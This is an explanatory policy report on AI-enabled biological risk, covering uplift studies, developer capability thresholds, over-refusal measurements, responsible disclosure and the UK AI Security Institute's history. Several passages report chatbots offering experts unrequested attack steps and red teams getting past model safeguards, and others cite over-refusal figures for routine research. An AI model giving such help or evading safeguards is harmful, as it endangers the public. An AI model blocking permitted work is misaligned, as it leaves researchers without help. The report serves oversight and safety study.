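# Government Responses to AI-Enabled Biological Risk, and Responsible Disclosure Between AI Developers

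## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and who is trying to manage it?

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that artificial intelligence will help someone start a disease outbreak or make a biological weapon. Such a weapon uses a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease) or a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces). People can make these weapons without AI, and *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a guide for US policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the point that pathogens and toxins can already do serious, widespread harm without it. This is why biosecurity, meaning measures to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological agents, existed long before AI chatbots.

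AI could change both how many people are able to carry out a biological attack and how bad the worst attack would be. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers fund, distinguishes these two effects. AI lowers the barriers to entry when it substitutes for expertise, letting untrained people use existing biological methods. It raises the ceiling of harm when it lets skilled people make something worse than they could have made without it. Specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that a large group of academics wrote for governments.

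Real actors may fit both descriptions. Several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* named Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995 and killed 13 people. Sarin is a chemical, so the attack is evidence of motive but not of biological skill, and the fear is that an AI system might give such a group that skill. US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably keep offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a note by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

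### From an intention to an attack

An attacker first has to plan, which includes deciding to use biology, gathering information and working out what to do. The attacker then has to acquire equipment, supplies and biological material, make the agent in a laboratory, turn it into something usable and release it, after which it may spread. Batalis draws the main distinction between planning and the later stages, because after planning a digital design has to become a physical thing. The stages seldom run in order, since experiments fail and people repeat earlier steps. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose introduced an early analysis of this kind for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They examined the process step by step to find where AI tools affect it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its own chart of the process on their work.

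The answer depends on the type of AI. A chatbot, a general-purpose model that answers in ordinary language, helps most with planning, where it can explain concepts and point to techniques. Batalis objected in 2024 that much of this was already available in scientific papers, online guides and videos. That is true, but a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a novice can find relevant information and put it in context faster with a chatbot than with a search engine. Models that handle video and sound can also advise people while they work, so chatbots can help somewhat with the making stage, where beginners usually fail.

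Developers train biological AI models on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, so that the models can predict or design molecules. These models could considerably help an attacker who wants to modify a pathogen, but many attackers could skip that step and use a natural one. Researchers have already used such a model to generate a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria and not people. Many designs of this sort fail, and laboratory testing is the only way to find out which ones work.

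AI agents connect general-purpose models with biological AI models. An agent is a general-purpose model with planning, memory and access to other software, which let it carry out a series of tasks by itself. Biological AI models are awkward to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the inputs and interpret technical outputs. An agent might do all of this for someone who couldn't. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the US think tank RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can manage the initial interactions with such tools. The result is modest, and they call for targeted tests of whether agents can also design. The Frontier Model Forum describes a near future in which agents coordinate experiments through cloud laboratories (automated facilities that customers operate remotely).

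Much of the work of making a biological weapon is still physical. Some experts argue that novices would struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to perform complex procedures, whatever advice they had. Alarming AI answers about one stage are therefore limited evidence of whether someone could complete the whole process. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that no one can test the whole process without building a weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same article that there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk.

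Researchers can measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If people with only a search engine succeed just as often, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answers look dangerous. Uplift studies make this comparison directly, often on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Developers also use the idea in their capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they commit to stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds that companies had published and found slight variations on one test of whether a model significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

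### Why a ban would cost medicine

If AI systems refused to discuss dangerous biology, they would also withhold help from beneficial research, because the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts and methods serve good and bad ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples, and Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, made the same point to the Irish Times about antidotes. Someone who wants to block a virus can ask how it enters a cell in the same words as someone who wants to spread it.

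Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because its own assessments indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checked each request and sent anything biological to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted that so it could release the model to everyone else weeks or months sooner. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, and Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers therefore cannot yet use Fable 5 for their work.

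Other companies set different limits. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published studies. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from filters that providers run separately from the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The researchers come mainly from two biotechnology firms that would benefit from looser filters, and they concede that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. Even so, differences in how dangerous the models are probably don't explain the whole spread. Companies also seem to disagree about how much routine research to block for the sake of safety.

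A ban at a few large companies would also miss much of the field. Many biological AI models come from university groups that publish them openly, as scientists usually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Anyone can download an open model and remove any safeguards its makers added.

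Several developers now favour trusted access, a compromise that gives vetted users capabilities the public does not get. The difficulty then lies in judging the user rather than the question. Batalis warns that vetting users well is slow and expensive because there are many research institutions, scientists move between them, and new companies and small foreign institutes lack an established reputation.

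### Who does what

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide what their models will do and for whom. They build safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious use. They also carry out red-teaming, in which testers try, with permission, to make a system do what it should not. Outside specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio do some of the testing.

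Government testing institutes examine the same models independently. The first was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The government argued that the institute was needed because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own products, and because only governments hold the very sensitive knowledge that some national-security tests require. Ministers also thought it could serve as a trusted intermediary between companies, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they tell one another.

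Health and defence agencies are responsible for the physical side of the risk. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly regulate who may possess, use and transfer certain high-risk pathogens and toxins. Defence and intelligence agencies monitor hostile weapons programmes. Batalis found that these duties are scattered across the US government and that departments coordinate too little.

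Companies that make DNA to order can check which sequence a customer wants and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This check, called DNA synthesis screening, may catch an attacker that chatbot filters didn't stop.

Competing AI developers work together on biological risk through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's AI-Bio Workstream tries to bring them to a common view of the threats, tests and safeguards.

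These groups overlap. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so the two developers will help fund a body whose second task concerns their own products.

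### Sharing, reporting and responding

Responsible disclosure means telling those who can fix a danger before, or instead of, telling the public. A red team might do this after discovering that a model's biological safeguards are weak. The practice is familiar in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the manufacturer and gives it time to release a fix. It fits biology less well because some dangers can't be undone. A company can fix the filter on a model it hosts, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, or make a published laboratory method secret again.

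People use several terms loosely to describe what happens to such a finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the following three activities.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone has identified an incident |
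| Direction | Many directions | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

If the company warns its competitors about the weak safeguard, that is information sharing. This can happen before anyone is harmed, and the competitors may offer something in return. If a user later gets dangerous help through the gap, and the law counts that as an incident, the company must notify a designated authority, which is incident reporting. Incident response includes closing the account, fixing the filter, and calling in outside investigators or the police. All three can happen in the same week. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account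 of five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Blocking the conversations was incident response, and publishing the cases was information sharing. Whether the law required Anthropic to file a formal report is a separate question.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that confusing the three is harmful. If telling peers about a near-miss creates a legal duty to report it, companies will share fewer near-misses. If the law defines an incident too broadly, the authority will receive many trivial reports and may overlook the serious one. A short deadline can force a company to explain a failure before understanding it. The authority may also lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

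These are sensible points, but they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting, and companies generally prefer narrow duties. One weakness of voluntary sharing is that a government learns only what a company chooses to tell it. The Forum's members do exchange findings under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, meaning those that could contribute to large-scale harm.

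All three activities are harder in biology because of information hazards, the risk that true information will do harm by reaching people who would misuse it. A tester who writes down exactly what a model revealed creates a document worth stealing. A vaguer warning may still create an attention hazard by pointing would-be attackers to an idea or weakness they had not considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that publishing the results of safety tests may increase the risks the tests are meant to measure. Some testers therefore withhold their results entirely, so outsiders cannot check them.

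Withholding the details of a finding also hinders defenders, who need the same details to act on it that an attacker would need to misuse it. An engineer cannot fix a filter without knowing what got through it. A DNA synthesis company cannot screen for a new sequence of concern without knowing the sequence, and a health agency that hears only that a model has a dangerous ability does not know which vaccines or treatments to prepare.

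## How much do AI systems help someone who would misuse biology?

AI models now outscore specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the largest laboratory trial so far, however, novices with AI models completed a demanding set of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Written tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but answering questions is very different from carrying out an attack. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they take so long that developers have usually released newer models before the results appear. Most of this testing concerns large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

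### Question sets

Question sets measure what a model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge to a written problem. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with academic colleagues, has 322 questions about failed experiments. A typical question describes how someone grew a virus and what happened to it, then asks what most likely went wrong. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio said in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that his team wanted questions no search engine could answer, including some about know-how that scientists pass on to colleagues and may never write down. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

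UK AISI sees the same pattern on questions it keeps private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems, and the UK government says it will use the findings to inform policy. Human experts scored 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions and 48% on a similar chemistry set. Models overtook the biology experts early in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts. On questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% in biology, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which puts them a little above 80%. In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time on questions that include images, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish.

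These scores don't show that a novice would get the same quality of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, which details matter or whether the answer is wrong. Virologists who score 22% still run working laboratories, so the test can't directly measure whether someone can do the work. A further problem is that other LLMs mark the answers to AISI's open-ended troubleshooting questions, and AISI says it is still working on how to check those markers.

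### Tasks on a computer

Longer tasks test whether a model, or a person using one, can produce something usable. AISI asked models to write protocols (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work) and scored each protocol from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. Models began writing feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed a selection of them in a laboratory.

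AISI also compared non-experts who used LLMs to write a protocol for recovering a virus with a group that used only the internet. The LLM group had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This does not mean 4.7 times the success rate. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, just over half of the LLM group would have. This is a large effect, and the whole interval lies well above 1. But participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

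Models do worse when a task has many parts that depend on each other. AISI gave them web search and specialist software and asked them to design plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences from a general description, but they struggled to finish the design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI nonetheless estimates that this sort of help could cut the work from weeks to days. By late November 2026, AISI had not listed a second edition of the report among its publications, so these figures describe models released up to October 2025.

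*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of novices on such tasks. "In silico" means on a computer. The study covered eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, and most completed one task under one condition. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and could compare answers from several models.

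Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores were also available on four question sets for experts who had used the internet but no LLM, and novices with LLMs beat these experts on three of the four. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 28% and the experts scored 22%.

The multiple makes the result sound bigger than it is. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post whose writer worked with AI assistants, gives the underlying rates as about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them, and rightly stresses that the novices still got most of the answers wrong. The comparison with experts is also a little unfair, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. However, one of the virology tasks came with the key scientific paper, which the internet group would otherwise have had to find. Zhang and colleagues think this probably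 reduced the measured uplift on that task.

Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. The novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could, whether because they asked poor questions or because they overruled good answers. This could be reassuring, since access to a capable model isn't enough to make someone capable. But it is also a reason to expect uplift to grow even if the models don't improve, because people will learn to use them better. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

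### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs help with physical work. Their trial, run by the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the largest published trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in LLM use. They then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

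The participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

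Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups differed by one person, and the group with LLMs had the lower completion rate, which is the opposite of what uplift would produce.

The result doesn't rule out uplift, because so few people succeeded in either group that chance could easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs, and outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%, but the actual rates were much lower. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance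 of detecting an effect if LLMs had truly doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if LLMs had tripled them.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the LLM group for 21 of them.

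Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, if 20% of novices could do a task with the internet, 28% could do it with an LLM. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, but the interval includes 1, so the result is still compatible with no benefit. They also chose this analysis after the trial had ended, which makes it weaker evidence than the test they had registered in advance. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful number for policy, because it means that LLMs of mid-2025 are unlikely to have made novices several times more successful at this kind of task. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team also says that a large effect is unlikely but that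 there were signs of a modest one.

There are two possible explanations for why excellent test scores didn't turn into better laboratory work. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation, since a video can show how to hold a pipette. The other is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that LLMs often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

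Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see which explanation fits better. They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, which starts with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who asked for materials, the trial had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of those 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Comparing those 12 successes with the original 56 had made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle.

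That shifts a good part of the blame from the novices' lab work to the models' advice. It probably shifts slightly too much, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If so, the trial is a poor guide to what the same novices could do now. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

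The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks they practised into one project. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, but the funders had no authority over the design.

AISI has briefly described its own laboratory studies, which sound more worrying. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for that relationship in the cell-growing task and did not find it. Such a correlation is weak evidence that LLMs help anyway, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder. Until AISI releases the designs and numbers, the published trial should carry more weight.

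### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays an attacker, questions a model at length and judges whether its replies would help. Anthropic did this with biosecurity experts as early as 2023. The method can uncover things nobody thought to put in a question set. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that one chatbot had given him steps in a hypothetical attack that he had not asked for, with a cunning he found "chilling". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has tested these systems for years, described answers that combined science with strategic planning. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays both accounts.

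Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Outsiders can't check who is right, because publishing the transcripts could be dangerous. Red-teaming also has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. An expert may get far more from a model than a novice would, because the expert knows which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but it notes that a model's answer to a forbidden question may still be wrong, or in terms that a novice can't use.

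Red-teaming is therefore better at finding dangers than at measuring them. If an expert reports that a model has offered a worrying idea, developers have something specific to investigate and fix, but a government can't work out from that report how many more people could now carry out an attack.

### Where developers say their models stand

Developers use all these kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" level in biology covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied this level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. This was a precaution, and OpenAI did not claim to have proved that the system gave such help.

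Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known types of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups make novel weapons, which could do much more harm. In its latest system cards, which are its published reports on testing each new model, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached.

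These are the companies' own judgements, since each company writes its thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean. "Reached" can mean only that a company couldn't rule out a risk, which may be because its evidence is thin. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, and that earlier uplift studies in the field had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

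This explains how a company can treat a threshold as reached while a randomised trial finds no significant uplift. It is harder to reconcile with what the same companies told the New York Times about their chatbots' answers. A particular transcript may well be harmless even if the model as a whole is not, but a company that restricts a model because it might help a novice build a weapon is in a weak position to dismiss experts who say the model offered such help.

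The evidence for CB-2 is even thinner. Most of the published trials study novices, whereas CB-2 concerns people who already have skills or resources. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, who can recognise and discard bad suggestions. If that is typical, we can infer hardly anything about experts from a trial that finds little benefit for beginners.

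### Biological AI models

Biological AI models need different tests, because they don't explain anything to a novice. The tests should measure whether these models can design something that a skilled person could not have designed without them.

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing models of this kind could help design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. Models might suggest changes to an existing pathogen, but scientists lacked good enough data on how a pathogen's genetic sequence relates to traits such as how easily it spreads. The committee therefore advised the government to watch for new data sets that might remove this limit.

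In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had helped to compose complete, working genomes. The Hindustan Times reports that sixteen of the designs became bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and killed the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. This suggests that AI can now design a working virus, but it doesn't show that a model could design a human pathogen, let alone one that spreads well. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who worked on the bacteriophages, said that newer versions of Evo could create new toxins as well as proteins that might help to fight cancer.

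Some specialists worry more about AI models made for biological research than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of models like Claude on today's biosecurity risk "relatively limited", but thought that this could change as developers improve biological models. His remarks appear in enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Governments may also struggle to identify the dangerous models. General-purpose models improve mainly with more computing power and data, so the most powerful ones come from a few rich companies. But a fairly small biological model with the right data can design a new bacteriophage, and many more groups could build such a model.

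Pannu, Inglesby and colleagues proposed in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that testers concentrate on capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. Almost any useful biological model could contribute to some harm, and testing for every possible harm would be slow and would burden much ordinary science. The two outcomes they rank highest are making it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and making it easier to create new variants, or entirely new agents, that could start a pandemic. The specific capabilities to test for follow from these outcomes and resemble the categories biologists already use for high-risk laboratory research, such as changes that help a pathogen spread or escape immunity.

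The proposal gives testers a manageable list and puts the tests before release, which matters for models that developers intend to publish openly. How to run the tests is less clear. A convincing demonstration that a model can design a more dangerous pathogen would produce the design, so testers have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how well the results apply to dangerous pathogens.

AISI began publishing work on biological models in October 2026. In one study, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will achieve less. In another, it found that removing hazardous data before training worked as a safeguard for open protein models, though further training might undo it.

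### Tacit skill, materials and production

Sceptics accept that LLMs can help with planning but argue that planning was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, describes a sequence of physical steps that must all succeed, most of which need equipment, materials and hands-on skill. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole sequence works less than 1% of the time. Help with a few steps would leave the overall chance very low. She adds that the Active Site trial used a virus simpler than influenza and did not cover releasing it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

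Olvera's arithmetic also shows why small gains could matter. Suppose that LLMs made each of her seven steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, which is the pooled estimate from the trial. Each step would then work 71% of the time and the whole sequence about 9% of the time, more than ten times as often as before. If LLMs helped with only three of the steps, the whole sequence would work about 2% of the time. These figures are not a forecast, because her 50% chance of success per step is only an illustration and the steps of a real project are not independent. But they do mean that the sceptics' case depends on AI giving almost no help with several of the steps, rather than on the number of steps.

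In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute that tacit skill is such a step. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial partly supports them. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which beginners usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. But few people completed the harder tasks, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be easier. Tacit skill seems to be a strong barrier to only some laboratory work, and where it is weak, people may not need AI to get past it.

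The record of actual attacks doesn't settle the dispute either. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have deep biological expertise. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Both facts are good news, but attacks were already so rare that one would expect the same record if AI had only recently made them somewhat easier.

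Materials and equipment are a separate barrier, which the trial did not test because Active Site supplied both. This barrier may be getting lower for reasons that have little to do with AI. Anyone can buy synthetic DNA and pay other laboratories to do parts of the work, as SFist notes, and a chatbot could help coordinate the orders.

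## How did the UK make biosecurity a priority of its AI institute?

Biological risk was one of the first reasons the British government gave for testing AI models itself. Since 2023 its testing organisation, UK AISI, has changed its name three times and served three prime ministers, and it has kept biology on its list of subjects while dropping others. Its legal position has hardly changed. It still tests only what companies agree to show it, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

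### From a taskforce to an institute

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded all three to let the government test new models before release. A taskforce that his government had set up a month earlier, modelled on its Covid vaccine unit, would run the tests. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had reached such an agreement with the leading developers.

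The taskforce began with almost no qualified staff. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, the science and technology department had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that an AI system that got better at modelling biology could worsen biosecurity threats, just as one that got better at writing software could worsen cyber threats. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since companies would otherwise be judging themselves.

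The taskforce's first researchers came from AI rather than biology. Computer Weekly listed DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations among the places they had worked. The director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. The taskforce turned to partners for biological expertise, including RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that received a contract in October 2023 alongside two AI companies. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) describes the contracts' purpose as studying how AI can improve human abilities in specialised fields, which is close to what researchers now call uplift. By the end of that October, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the research team had tripled and there were 11 partner organisations, some of them specialists in biosecurity.

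Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its founding paper set four priorities for testing. The first was dual-use capabilities, with biological and chemical science among the examples. The other three were harms to society (such as bias and discrimination), weak safeguards, and loss of human control.

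The institute's ties to national security grew over the following months. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and an advisory board that included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That month it published its first test results, which covered chemistry and biology as one of four areas. Hogarth wrote that the team particularly wanted to know how AI agents might help a malicious person commit cybercrime or cause chemical or biological harm.

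Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons as its first example of a serious risk. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

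The new name mostly confirmed an existing priority. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had always been on security. But fewer other topics now competed with biology for staff and attention. Kyle made the change without a new law, so a later minister could just as easily make biology a lower priority.

There has been no sign of that so far. In July 2026 the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the national plan, promised faster work on defences against AI-assisted biological threats. However, the institute's most prominent warning of the year was about a different danger. In November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary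 committee concern systems that could improve themselves without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Loss of control may now rival biology as the institute's top priority.

### The chemical and biological team

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says less about its work on chemistry and biology than about its other subjects. *Our Research Agenda* places this work under "dual-use science", meaning the risks from "AI systems highly capable at scientific tasks" and from their misuse. It states in a footnote that it will not cover the details. The other five subjects listed, from cyber misuse to the manipulation of people, have no such footnote.

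The institute's published results give a better idea of what the team does. They cover laboratory advice, troubleshooting, the design of biological material, how much of a scientific task an AI agent can finish by itself, and whether safeguards hold.

The agenda describes how AISI studies cyber misuse. Researchers first work with security agencies to identify how AI could contribute to a serious attack, then decide which abilities a model would need for it. They test for those abilities with automated tasks and expert red-teaming, and they plan to run uplift studies. The chemical and biological team probably works in much the same way, since AISI has published biology results from automated questions and uplift studies.

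AISI can have a model attempt a 32-step cyberattack from start to finish on a simulated company network. It can't run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the team has to test separate pieces and judge how they would fit together.

The team's results also mean little without those of the safeguards team. A model with extensive knowledge of virology that reliably refuses to misuse it may be safer than a weaker model that answers every request. One team therefore has to find out what help a model could give an attacker, while the safeguards team has to find out how hard that help would be to get. The safeguards team includes a red team, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, that tries to extract answers a model should refuse to give.

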